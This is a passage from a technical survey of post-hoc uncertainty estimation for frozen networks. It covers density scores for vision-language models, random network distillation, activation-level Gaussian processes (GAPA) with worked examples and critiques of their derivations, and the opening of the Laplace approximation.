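The nearest-neighbour distance is also a rough estimate of density, because a short distance to the $k$-th neighbour means many reference vectors lie nearby. Another approach is to train a flexible density model on the vectors and use $-\log p(z)$ as the score. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models such as CLIP. These models turn images and texts into vectors of unit length, called embeddings, and place matching images and texts close together. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases like "a photo of a dog".

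REPVLM starts with points spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. A side network learns a velocity for each point and time that moves the points until they are distributed like the reference embeddings. To score a new embedding, REPVLM runs this movement backwards and adds up how much it compresses or expands the space along the way, which gives the density. Five steps are enough, and they add about 6% to the computation of a prediction. The side network has to be trained on image–caption pairs, but the vision-language model stays frozen.

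### Why low density might mean high uncertainty

Ju and colleagues define the epistemic uncertainty of an input $x$ as the total variance of its embedding $f(x;\theta)$ over all the weights $\theta$ that are plausible given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$U(x) = \operatorname{Tr}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\, f(x;\theta).$$

Computing this directly for a large model is impractical, so they argue in three steps that embedding density can stand in for it.

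The argument begins with sensitivity to the weights. Let $J(x)$ be the derivative of the embedding with respect to the weights, and let $\Sigma_\theta$ be the covariance of the plausible weights. If the embedding changes almost linearly with the weights over the plausible range, then

$$U(x) \approx \operatorname{Tr}\left(J(x)\,\Sigma_\theta\, J(x)^T\right).$$

Inputs whose embeddings are sensitive to the weights are therefore uncertain. The rest of the argument uses only the overall size of $J(x)$, which requires the further simplifying assumption that the weights are about equally uncertain in every direction. Without it, a large $J(x)$ might not mean high uncertainty, because $J(x)$ could be large only along directions that the training data had already determined.

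The next step connects sensitivity to the density of the training data. If training has minimised the average loss $\ell$, its gradient is zero:

$$\int (\nabla_z \ell)^T J(x)\, p(x)\, dx = 0.$$

This constrains only an average. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so $J(x)$ could still be large for a common kind of input. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that, because the network is smooth, sensitivity tends to be small where training inputs are dense, while nothing constrains it elsewhere.

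Finally, they assume that the density of the embeddings is proportional to the density of the inputs. Training on matching pairs tends to gather similar inputs into tight clusters and leave rare ones in sparse regions. But the network discards information, so an unfamiliar image can still be embedded in a dense region. Ju and colleagues say that proving such networks preserve density is an open problem.

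Each step of the argument relies on an unproved assumption, so the argument makes the score plausible but does not establish it. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler analogy. If a predictor averages the roughly $n\,p(x)$ training examples near an input, the variance of its estimate is proportional to $1/(n\,p(x))$, so doubling the local density halves the variance. But a deep network is not a local average, so this analogy is also only suggestive. The support for density scores therefore comes mostly from experiments.

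### How well density scores find errors

Ju and colleagues sorted test images by their score, removed the most uncertain ones in steps, and measured CLIP's accuracy on the rest. With a reference set of one million image–caption pairs or fewer, accuracy on the most certain tenth of ImageNet was about 73%. A much simpler score, the cosine similarity between an embedding and the average embedding, gave 69–71%. A mixture of several Gaussians gave 66–68%.

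The reported near-perfect correlation between uncertainty and error sounds stronger than it is, because it compares the share of images removed with the accuracy on the rest. A value of 1 means only that accuracy rose at every step, and the cosine score also reached 1 in most tests. A negative correlation is more informative. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the correlation for the Gaussian mixture was between −0.76 and −1, so removing the images it rated most unusual lowered accuracy, which shows that a poor density model can be worse than none.

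REPVLM failed in a similar way on SigLIP, another vision-language model. On ImageNet, its correlation was −0.69, 0.57 or −0.29, depending on the reference set. Ju and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's embeddings also capture texture, so their density reflects more than the content of the image. Most errors on ordinary photographs are confusions between similar classes, which density does not measure. Ranking these photographs by the length of the embedding before scaling gave 86% accuracy on the most certain tenth, against 78–79% for REPVLM. Discarding the length may improve OOD detection but remove a useful signal of ordinary errors.

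Density also cannot separate inputs the model handles badly from inputs that are merely rare. Ju and colleagues warn that images of under-represented groups may therefore get high uncertainty scores, and they recommend that people review high-scoring images instead of removing them automatically.

GeoFlowVLM, from the same group, addresses one weakness of REPVLM. When scoring a classification, REPVLM adds the scores of the image embedding $e_I$ and the embedding of the predicted class $e_T$, as if the two were independent. GeoFlowVLM learns their joint density:

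$$u = -\log p(e_I) - \log p(e_T \mid e_I).$$

Suppose CLIP labels an ordinary photograph of a dog as a teapot. Dog photographs and the word "teapot" may both be common, but captions for dog photographs rarely mention teapots, so the second term is large.

Nautiyal and colleagues compared three methods on five image collections, using both CLIP and SigLIP. Accuracy on the most certain tenth of images was higher with GeoFlowVLM than with REPVLM in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. GeoFlowVLM was the best of the three methods in seven settings. ProbVLM, an older method, did better in the other three, including ImageNet with SigLIP (83.5% against 81.0%). GeoFlowVLM takes about three times as long as REPVLM to score an image, but still less than a millisecond. Both methods measure novelty relative to a substitute for CLIP's and SigLIP's training data.

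The joint density also gives an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which an unlabelled cache cannot provide. For example, the caption "a pet" fits photographs of both cats and dogs. GeoFlowVLM compares the distribution of images that fit a caption with the distribution of all images, and assigns higher uncertainty to captions that narrow the possibilities less. Nautiyal and colleagues tested this on text-to-image and image-to-text searches. In all 16 settings, searches with higher uncertainty tended to be less accurate, and no other method they tested was as consistent. The estimate is possible because the reference set pairs images with captions, which supply information about outcomes.

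### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures novelty without storing vectors or estimating a density. It uses two side networks with the same architecture. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $u$ starts from different random weights and learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the reference inputs. Each network has $K$ outputs, and the score is the average squared error:

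$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(u_i(x) - g_i(x)\right)^2.$$

The predictor is trained to match the target's outputs, so training needs no labels. Its error should be small near the reference inputs, where it has learned to match the target, and larger elsewhere. The side networks can take either the raw inputs or the frozen network's activations. If they take raw inputs, the score measures how novel the input is but does not reflect how the frozen network represents it.

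A linear example shows how the score works and one of its weaknesses. Let the target be $g = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and let the predictor start as $u = -x_1 + x_2$. Suppose $x_2 = 0$ for every reference input. Training corrects the coefficient of $x_1$ to 2 but never changes the coefficient of $x_2$, because that coefficient has no effect on the training error. At the point (0, 1), the squared error is $(1 - 3)^2 = 4$, so the score correctly detects a new direction. At (100, 0) the error is zero, even if every reference input had $x_1$ below 1. Real side networks are not linear, but they can also generalise well to inputs far from the reference set, and those inputs would then get low scores.

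*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, half of this squared error, averaged over $K$ outputs, has the same distribution as the variance among $K + 1$ separately trained networks. The error is halved because the target and the predictor both start with random weights, which doubles the variance of their difference.

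The result assumes that:

- the networks are infinitely wide;
- training uses squared error on a fixed dataset, processes all the data at once in infinitesimally small steps, and runs until it converges;
- the target, the predictor and the ensemble members have the same architecture and independent random starting weights.

Under these conditions, the variance of the ensemble does not depend on the labels its members learn, so a label-free method can match it. But the ensemble consists of networks like the side networks, so if the frozen network has a different architecture, the score does not measure how much retrained copies of it would disagree. The match is also between distributions, so the score from a single run can be noisy. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/K}$ times its mean, or 50% of the mean with $K = 8$ outputs and 6% with 512.

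Ordinary random network distillation does not give a Bayesian posterior, even in this limit. Two different kernels govern its error. One describes the random functions that the networks compute before training, and the other, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, describes how a training step at one input changes the output at another. Zanger and colleagues make the two agree by replacing the target with

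$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_{\vartheta} u(x;\vartheta_0)^T \psi^*,$$

where $\vartheta_0$ are the predictor's starting weights and $\psi^*$ is a vector of independent random numbers, with zeros in the places that correspond to the last layer. The error at $x$ is then a random draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

where $X$ is the set of reference inputs. This is the noise-free Gaussian-process variance with $\Theta$ as the kernel, and it equals the posterior variance of an infinitely wide Bayesian network.

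Zanger and colleagues checked both results on small networks with 10 training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between the errors and the ensemble variances shrank as the networks became wider. Practical networks also change their internal features during training, which the infinite-width limit rules out. It is an open question how closely the equivalence holds for them.

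## Replacing activation functions with Gaussian processes

Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) attaches a variance to the network's activations and carries it through the remaining layers, so that every logit has a mean and a variance. The means are the same logits that the frozen network produces. A distance score, by contrast, is a separate number that doesn't change the network's probabilities.

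Before GAPA, Morales-Alvarez, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues modelled activation functions as one-dimensional Gaussian processes in *Activation-level uncertainty in deep neural networks*, while giving every weight a single value. Their method learns the activation functions while training the network, so it can't be added to an already trained one. GAPA avoids this limitation by setting up each Gaussian process so that its mean doesn't need to be learned.

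### Keeping the original function as the mean

For each unit $i$ in a layer with pre-activation vector $z$, GAPA replaces the activation function $\phi$ with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is $\phi(z_i)$. Its observations are the values of $\phi$ at the cached points, $y^{(m)} = \phi(z_i^{(m)})$, which can be computed without labels.

When the prior mean $m$ is not zero, the updated mean of a Gaussian process is

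$$\text{mean}(z) = m(z) + \mathbf{k}^T (K + s^2 I)^{-1}\,\bigl(y - m(Z)\bigr),$$

where $Z$ is the set of cached points. The observations enter only through the residual $y - m(Z)$, the gap between what was observed and what the prior mean predicted. In GAPA both equal $\phi(Z)$, so the residual is zero and

$$\text{mean}(z) = \phi(z_i)$$

at every $z$, however far it lies from the cache and whatever the kernel.

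A one-dimensional case shows why the prior mean matters. Let $\phi$ be ReLU, let the cache hold the pre-activations 0 and 1, and use the RBF kernel from the first section with $c = \lambda = 1$ and no noise. The prior mean already matches ReLU's outputs of 0 and 1 at the cached points, so the updated mean is still 0.5 at 0.5 and 3 at 3. With a prior mean of zero and the same observations, the updated mean would be 0.55 at 0.5 but only 0.20 at 3, because a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean away from its data. Replacing ReLU with that function in a trained network would ruin the network's predictions.

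The derivation isn't specific to ReLU and works even for a function that returns its input unchanged. Bergna and colleagues in effect used such a function when they attached GAPA to a network that separates pets from their background. They added the variance to a 64-number summary of the image in the middle of the network, and the later layers spread it over the pixels.

### What the variance measures

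The variance is the usual one for a Gaussian process:

$$\sigma_i^2(z) = k_i(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_i^T (K_i + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_i.$$

The noise variance $s^2$ is now just a tiny constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable, since the observations contain no noise.

In the example, the kernel value between the two cached points is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$. A new pre-activation of 0.5 lies halfway between them and has a kernel value of $e^{-1/8} = 0.882$ with each, so

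$$\sigma^2(0.5) = 1 - \frac{2 \times 0.882^2}{1 + 0.607} \approx 0.03.$$

At 3, the kernel values are 0.011 and 0.135, so the variance is about 0.97, almost the full prior variance. If the cache held only the point at 1, the variance at 0.5 would be $1 - 0.882^2 \approx 0.22$.

GAPA treats the activation function as unknown away from the cache, even though its value is known exactly everywhere (ReLU returns 3 at 3). This represents uncertainty about how the later layers behave on activations unlike those the training inputs produced. Training adjusted those layers' weights to handle the activations it produced and gave no information about others. Representing the uncertainty this way is a modelling choice and does not follow from applying Bayes' rule to the network's weights. Only experiments can show whether the resulting variance is large where the network errs.

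The variance depends more on whether there is a cached training point nearby than on how many there are. Because the observations are noiseless, a single cached point reduces the variance at its position to almost zero. A single outlier in the training data therefore lowers the variance around it, much as a dense cluster does, whereas a density model such as REPVLM would mark that region as unusual.

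The variance also cannot exceed the prior variance $c_i^2$. In a ReLU network, the logits can keep growing as an input moves away from the data, while the variance GAPA adds at a layer levels off.

In the 2026 version of GAPA, the RBF kernel compares the layer's whole pre-activation vectors and has a separate amplitude $c_i$ for each unit. One appendix gives the kernel as a function of a single unit's value, but the main text and the neighbour search both use vectors. The difference matters for the earlier example of two activations that usually rise and fall together. At the point (1, −1), each value is common on its own, but the combination is unusual. Unlike separate kernels on single values, a kernel on vectors can detect this if no cached vector lies nearby.

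Using whole vectors has a further consequence, which Bergna and colleagues do not discuss. The length-scale is the same for every unit in the layer, so the kernels of two units differ only in their amplitudes. Apart from the effect of the tiny constant $s^2$, the variance therefore splits into two factors,

$$\sigma_i^2(z) = c_i^2\,u(z),$$

where $u(z)$ runs from 0 at a cached point to 1 far from all of them. If GAPA sits only at the last hidden layer, the variances of all the logits are fixed multiples of $u(z)$ and rise and fall together. In that position, GAPA adds one unfamiliarity score per input, as the nearest-neighbour method does. The difference is that $u(z)$ arrives in units of logits, so that one can combine it with the network's own outputs.

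### Setting the amplitude and length-scale

GAPA has observed values of a kind, but maximising their probability, the usual way to choose kernel settings, does not work here. The log of that probability is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,r^T (K + s^2 I)^{-1} r - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K + s^2 I) + \text{constant},$$

where $r$ is the residual. With $r = 0$ only the second term remains, and it is largest when the amplitude is zero. The prior mean fits the observations perfectly, so the best explanation of them is that there is no uncertainty at all.

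Bergna and colleagues instead fix both settings from simple statistics of the cache:

- The length-scale $\lambda$ is the median Euclidean distance between pairs of cached vectors, estimated from a million random pairs.
- The amplitude $c_i$ is the standard deviation of unit $i$'s pre-activation over the training inputs, with a minimum of $10^{-6}$.

The paper's appendix describes the distances used to compute $\lambda$ as distances between training inputs. But the kernel compares pre-activations, so the distances must be between pre-activation vectors, as the main text implies. Computing $\lambda$ from raw images would give a hidden layer a length-scale in the wrong units.

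The recipe adapts to the scale of each layer, since doubling every pre-activation would also double the median distance and leave $u(z)$ unchanged. But the median is a wide length-scale for some caches and a narrow one for others. Suppose that a new vector and its 50 nearest stored vectors all lie at distance $\lambda$ from one another, which can easily happen when hundreds of activations vary independently. Then $u(z) = 0.40$, so a typical input gets 40% of the maximum variance. At a distance of $2\lambda$ from the same 50 vectors, $u(z)$ is 0.97. If the training data form tight clusters instead, an ordinary input has neighbours much closer than the median distance, and its variance is near zero.

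The amplitude also has a weakness, because it reflects the spread of the pre-activation but not the effect of the activation function. For example, a ReLU unit whose pre-activation has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2 outputs zero for practically every training input, yet GAPA allows it a variance of up to 4. The unit can then add a lot of variance to the logits if its outgoing weights are large.

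### Conditioning on the nearest stored points

Using the whole cache is rarely possible. For 100,000 cached vectors, the kernel matrix has $10^{10}$ entries and takes up 40 GB, and solving the equations takes on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. GAPA reduces these requirements in two stages.

Before deployment, GAPA compresses the cache to $M$ inducing points, usually k-means averages. This still preserves the mean, even though an average may not be the activation vector of any real input, because the observation at each inducing point is the value of $\phi$ there. For each new input, GAPA finds the $q$ nearest inducing points and applies the variance formula only to those. With the default of $q = 50$, solving the equations takes about $50^3 = 125{,}000$ operations, whatever the size of the cache. Bergna and colleagues count a separate solution for every unit, but if the units in a layer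 share a length-scale, one solution per layer is nearly enough.

Dropping points never lowers the variance, so the 50 nearest points give at least as much variance as all $M$ inducing points would. This argument does not cover the compression to k-means averages, because the averages are not a subset of the cache. Gramacy and Apley, in *Local Gaussian process approximation for large computer experiments* (2013), call the use of nearest neighbours sensible but warn that the variance can be much larger than with all the data. They also note that the nearest points are usually not the best subset of a given size, and that the best subset depends on the kernel settings. Their method adds points one at a time, choosing each by how much it improves the prediction, which would be slow inside a network that has to produce predictions quickly.

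Bergna and colleagues tested values of $q$, the number of neighbours, from 1 to 500 on their digit classifier. As $q$ increased, negative log-likelihood fell from 0.092 to 0.081, expected calibration error fell from 0.062 to 0.015, and the AUROC for detecting clothing images rose from 0.950 to 0.963. Inference time rose from about 2 to 16 milliseconds. For a classifier of clothing images, detection stopped improving at about 50 neighbours and sometimes became slightly worse with more. OOD detection works well even with one neighbour, and adding more mainly improves the predicted probabilities.

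For large $M$, the neighbour search takes longer than the algebra. GAPA uses Faiss, a search library that can run an approximate search by grouping the stored vectors into clusters and looking through only a few of them. Bergna and colleagues say the time for such a search scales as $\log M$. In their timings for the digit classifier, however, the time beyond a fixed 7.5 seconds grew nearly in proportion to the number of stored vectors, from 2.6 seconds at 10,000 to 12.9 at 55,000. This is as expected from an exact search, which Faiss also offers and which they recommend for small and moderate caches. Anyone planning to store millions of vectors would need to time the approximate search directly.

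### A slip in the published derivation

The term "inducing points" comes from sparse Gaussian processes, and an appendix to the 2026 paper tries to derive GAPA's variance from that theory. Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, chose the inducing points so that the sparse approximation came as close as possible to the exact Gaussian process. In an extended report, *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, Titsias gives the variance as

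$$k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}^T K^{-1}\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{k}^T K^{-1} A\, K^{-1}\mathbf{k},$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between inducing points and $A$ is the covariance that remains in the function's values at those points after seeing the data.

When the data lie exactly at the inducing points, as in GAPA, Titsias's expression for $A$ simplifies to

$$A = s^2 K (K + s^2 I)^{-1}.$$

This $A$ tends to zero as the noise does, because noiseless observations fully determine the values at the observed points. The last term then disappears, leaving the standard formula. For any positive $s^2$, substituting this $A$ gives exactly the ordinary variance with $(K + s^2 I)^{-1}$ that GAPA computes.

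In their appendix, Bergna and colleagues take the limit of a different expression, $A = K(K + s^2 I)^{-1}K$, which tends to $K$. The last term then cancels the data term, and the variance becomes $k(z,z)$ everywhere, as if there were no cache. With one cached point at 1, the variance at 0.5 would be 1 − 0.78 + 0.78 = 1 instead of the correct 0.22. They note the cancellation but still state the correct formula. The error affects only the justification, because GAPA computes its variance from the correct formula.

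GAPA is only loosely related to Titsias's theory, because k-means does not minimise the distance to the exact Gaussian process and GAPA does not use the other cached vectors once it has the averages. It is simpler to view GAPA as an ordinary Gaussian process conditioned on $M$ representative points.

### Carrying the variance to the output

After the GAPA layer, each activation has a mean and a variance, and every later layer has to transform both. The means go through the network as before. For the variances, GAPA uses a separate rule for each kind of layer, so one pass gives the output variance without random sampling. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson et al., 2024) develops a similar scheme for networks with uncertain weights. When the weights are certain and the covariances are left out, its rules for linear layers and activation functions reduce to GAPA's.

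**Linear layers.** If $z = Wh + b$ and the entries of $h$ vary independently, then

$$\text{Var}(z_j) = \sum_i W_{ji}^2\,\text{Var}(h_i).$$

The constant $b$ shifts only the mean. For a logit that combines two activations with weights 2 and −1, the variance is (4 + 1) × 0.03 = 0.15 if each activation has a variance of 0.03, and 4.85 if each has a variance of 0.97.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and their errors have a covariance of 0.8. Their sum has variance 3.6 and their difference 0.4, but the rule gives 2 for both. Even if the errors were independent at the GAPA layer, they would become correlated after a linear layer, because its outputs share the same inputs. For example, two logits that both equal $h_1 + h_2$ are always equal, so their difference has variance 0. If each activation has variance 1, the rule gives each logit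 a variance of 2, and treating the logits as independent then gives their difference a variance of 4. This matters in a classifier, whose decision depends only on differences between logits.

Keeping the covariances takes much more memory and computation than keeping only the variances. For a vector of 3,072 numbers, the covariance matrix has 9.4 million entries, and a network that reads text would need one matrix for every token. Passing the matrix through a square linear layer takes about 58 billion multiplications, compared with 9.4 million for the variances alone. Bergna and colleagues tested a version called GAPA-Full on their small classifiers, and it appears to keep the covariances, judging by its name and running time. For the clothing classifier, it raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.941 to 0.990, while the test time rose from about 2 to 9 seconds. For the digit classifier,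 the AUROC rose only from 0.963 to 0.969. The covariances can therefore hold useful information that is lost when only the variances are kept.

When a later layer keeps its ordinary activation function $g$, GAPA approximates $g$ by its tangent at the input mean $\mu$. If the input variance is $\sigma^2$, the output then has mean $g(\mu)$ and variance $g'(\mu)^2\sigma^2$, so a steep function increases the uncertainty and a flat one reduces it.

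The approximation is good if the function is nearly straight over the range where the input is likely to lie. ReLU has a kink at zero, where the approximate output variance changes abruptly. For an input with mean 0.1 and variance 1, the approximation gives an output variance of 1 instead of the true 0.38. For an input with mean −0.1 and the same variance, it gives an output variance of 0 instead of 0.30, and an output mean of 0 instead of 0.35. The network's point prediction stays unchanged partly because the approximation ignores such shifts in the mean.

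Li and colleagues defend linearisation by citing a proof that it gives the best Gaussian approximation to a ReLU's output in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. But an approximation can do well on that measure and still have the wrong variance, as linearisation does when the mean input is just below zero.

**Several GAPA layers.** A second GAPA layer receives an uncertain input. GAPA computes the Gaussian-process variance at the mean of that input, using the inducing points nearest to the mean, and adds a term for the uncertainty about where the input really is:

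$$\text{Var}(a_i) = \sigma_i^2(\mu) + \phi'(\mu_i)^2\,\text{Var}(z_i).$$

In the earlier example with cached points at 0 and 1, the incoming pre-activation might have a variance of 0.25. At a mean of 0.5, the ReLU has slope 1, so the total variance is 0.03 from the Gaussian process plus 0.25 from the input, or 0.28. At a mean of −0.5, the slope is zero, so the total is just the Gaussian process variance, about 0.15. Each GAPA layer adds its own variance, which may be why using GAPA at all four layers of the digit classifier made its probabilities worse.

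The added term comes from McHutchon and Rasmussen's *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, which used it for regression on inaccurately measured inputs. They used the slope of the posterior mean and ignored uncertainty about that slope, because a fuller treatment had required much more computation without significantly improving results in earlier experiments. GAPA's shortcut also ignores how the Gaussian-process variance changes around the input's mean. With a single cached point at 1 and an input of mean 1 and variance 0.25, the Gaussian-process variance at the input's mean is zero, but its average over the possible inputs is 0.18. An exact calculation exists for the RBF kernel. McHutchon and Rasmussen found that it took longer than the shortcut but generally gave better predictions when the test inputs were noisy.

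### Normalisation and attention

Language models such as LLaMA need two further rules. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so that its entries keep a stable size, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor $\gamma_i$. The divisor depends on all the entries and is therefore uncertain too. Bergna and colleagues treat it as a constant:

$$\text{Var}(y_i) \approx \frac{\gamma_i^2}{s_x^2}\,\text{Var}(x_i), \qquad s_x^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^d \bigl(\mu_j^2 + \text{Var}(x_j)\bigr) + \varepsilon,$$

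where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. For means of 3 and 4, variances of 1 and $\gamma_i = 1$, the divisor squared is 13.5 and each output variance is 0.074. In reality, RMSNorm cancels any error that merely makes the whole vector longer or shorter, and the true variance of the first output is closer to 0.05. With independent errors in a vector of thousands of numbers, only a tiny part of the variance lies in that one direction, so the approximation costs little.

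Attention is the step that combines information across tokens. The network computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. The query of token $t$ and the key of token $s$ give a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ts}$ that sum to one. The output for token $t$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ts}$. Unlike its trained weights, the network computes the attention weights afresh for each input. All three vectors come from uncertain activations, so in principle both the attention weights and the values are uncertain.

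Bergna and colleagues derive rules for both but use only the uncertainty in the values. With the attention weights fixed, the output is a linear function of the values and

$$\text{Var}(y_{t,i}) = \sum_s a_{ts}^2\,\text{Var}(v_{s,i}).$$

They give two reasons. The calculation is much faster, and the variance grew quickly from layer to layer when the attention weights were uncertain, because the uncertainties of the weights and the values multiply. They expect that full covariances could limit this growth, but these are too computationally demanding at LLaMA's size, and they see no less demanding approximation that would be accurate enough.

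Ignoring covariances can assign variance to an output that is actually constant. If a token attends equally to two others whose values are both exactly 2, the two attention weights must sum to one, so the output is 2 however the attention is divided. If each score has a variance of 1, the linearised softmax gives each attention weight a variance of 0.125. A rule that treats the weights as independent then gives the output a variance of 2 × 0.125 × 2² = 1. Repeating such an error at every layer would soon swamp any real signal.

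Li and colleagues also keep the queries and keys fixed, but for a different reason. A softmax turns a Gaussian input into an output that is far from Gaussian, so the rest of the calculation would need further approximations if the queries and keys were uncertain.

Fixing the attention weights ignores the possibility that unfamiliar text can make a model attend to the wrong tokens. The remaining rule can also understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that the errors in different tokens' values are independent and so average out. If a token attends equally to 100 others whose values each have a variance of 1, the rule gives an output variance of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. But if the whole document is in an unfamiliar style, the errors may be largely the same for all 100 tokens, which would keep the true variance close to 1.

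### How the 2025 version differed

GAPA first appeared in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*, a shorter paper about regression that Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues published in 2025. It preserved the mean in the same way, but nearly everything that determines the size of the variance was different:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
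|---|---|---|
| Position | First hidden layer | Any chosen layers |
| Kernel compares | One unit's pre-activation | The layer's whole vector |
| Stored points | Quantiles of each unit's values | K-means averages or farthest-first selection |
| Length-scale | 25th percentile of distances between stored points | Median distance between random pairs |
| Squared amplitude | Variance of the activation, at least 1 | Variance of the pre-activation |
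| Linear layers | Full covariance | Variances only |
| Labels | For both variants | Only for noise in regression |

Each Gaussian process took input from only one unit, so the 2025 version could not detect unusual combinations of individually common values. The one-dimensional inputs did make it easy to choose which points to store. For each unit, Bergna and colleagues kept the smallest and largest training values and filled the range between them with evenly spaced quantiles. Their printed formula for the quantile levels is off by one step. For five points, it gives the three between the extremes levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 instead of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so it includes the maximum twice and omits the lower quartile.

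The larger difference is in the use of labels. The 2025 version had two variants, and both adjusted the variance to known outcomes. GAPA-Free fixed the kernel settings from the cache and then corrected the output variance with two learned numbers:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{final}} = \theta_1 \text{Var}_{\text{output}} + \theta_2.$$

The factor $\theta_1$ can correct an amplitude that is too large or too small for the task, and the offset $\theta_2$ can add constant aleatoric noise. Neither can be learned from the cached activations alone, because they do not show how large the network's errors are, so "free" here cannot mean label-free.

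GAPA-Variational learned the kernel settings themselves, together with a covariance for each unit's values at the stored points. That covariance plays the part of $A$ in Titsias's formula, so the variance no longer has to vanish at the stored points and can absorb noise in the outcomes. The training minimised the Gaussian negative log-likelihood of the labelled targets,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \sigma_i^2 + \left(\frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right] + \text{constant},$$

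where $\mu_i$ is the frozen network's prediction and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance that arrives at the output. An error that is large compared with $\sigma_i$ makes the second term large, and an unnecessarily wide variance makes the first term large. Computing the gradients means going backwards through the whole network, although its weights stay fixed.

The 2026 version drops this fitting, which makes it cheaper to attach and possible to use without labels. The price is that the size of the variance now depends on a median distance and a set of standard deviations that have no direct connection to the network's errors. For regression, Bergna and colleagues still needed labels, because a prediction of a house price or a flight delay is of little use without an estimate of the noise. They trained a small side network to predict the aleatoric variance from the hidden activations and added the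 result to GAPA's variance:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2(x) = \sigma_{\text{GAPA}}^2(x) + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x).$$

The side network minimises the same negative log-likelihood, with the frozen prediction as the mean. Its output is always positive, so it can increase a GAPA variance that is too small but cannot reduce one that is too large. It also learns only from labelled examples. If these resemble the cached inputs, it learns how noisy the outcomes are in familiar regions, but the extra variance in unfamiliar regions still depends on the kernel settings.

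## Placing the uncertainty on the weights instead

The Laplace approximation starts from Bayes' rule and treats the network's weights as uncertain, whereas GAPA treats the activation functions as uncertain. A weight gets a large variance if changing it a lot would barely worsen the network's fit to its training data, and predictions that depend on such weights become uncertain. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain requires little more than cached activations, but extending the calculation to the whole network requires gradients and far more memory.

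### From the curvature of the loss to a variance

Training typically minimises a loss on labelled examples plus a penalty on large weights. In Bayesian terms, the loss is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the labels. The penalty is the negative log of a prior distribution, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/a$ for each weight. Their sum $L(\theta)$ is, up to a constant, the negative log of the posterior, the distribution of the weights $\theta$ given the training data.

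The Laplace approximation expands this sum around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^T H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The first-order term is zero because the slope is zero at a minimum. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of $L$, which measure its curvature. Taking the exponential of $-L$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight, the standard deviation is 0.1 if the curvature is 100 and 1 if the curvature is 1.

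The Gaussian shape comes from stopping the expansion at the second-order term, so in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) call the result a pragmatic, local estimate around one trained solution. It leaves out quite different weights that would fit the data equally well. It also assumes that training reached a minimum, which is rarely exactly true of a downloaded network.

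Let $g(x;\theta)$ be the network's output, and let the Jacobian $J_i$ hold the derivative of each output for input $x_i$ with respect to each weight. The curvature then has three parts:

$$H = \sum_i \sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2 g_k(x_i) \;+\; \sum_i J_i^T \Lambda_i J_i \;+\; aI.$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$. For a softmax classifier, it is the predicted probability of class $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true class. The matrix $\Lambda_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops the first sum, which is small if the errors are small or if the outputs are nearly linear in the weights. Dropping it also ensures that no direction has negative curvature, as *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) notes.

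Dropping the first sum also removes the labels, which appear only in $r_{ik}$. In regression with noise variance $s^2$, $\Lambda_i$ is $I/s^2$. For a softmax output, it is $\text{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^T$, where $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities.

The last step carries the uncertainty from the weights to the output. One could draw random weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each set, but this can change the predictions. When Edeling and Coveney did so for a small network fitted to 1,000 noisy points on a curve, using the standard Bayesian posterior, the average prediction became clearly worse. The linearised Laplace approximation avoids this by replacing the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

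$$g_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta^*) + J(x)(\theta - \theta^*).$$

The output is then Gaussian, with mean $g(x;\theta^*)$ and covariance $J(x) H^{-1} J(x)^T$. The mean is exactly the frozen network's output, as in GAPA.

### The last layer alone

Suppose that the last layer is linear and has one output, $w^T f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the vector of activations that enters it. The outcomes $y_i$ have Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$, and all earlier weights count as certain. Then

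$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \left(y_i - w^T f(x_i)\right)^2 + \frac{a}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Differentiating once with respect to $w$ leaves $y_i$ in a term that does not depend on $w$. Differentiating again removes it:

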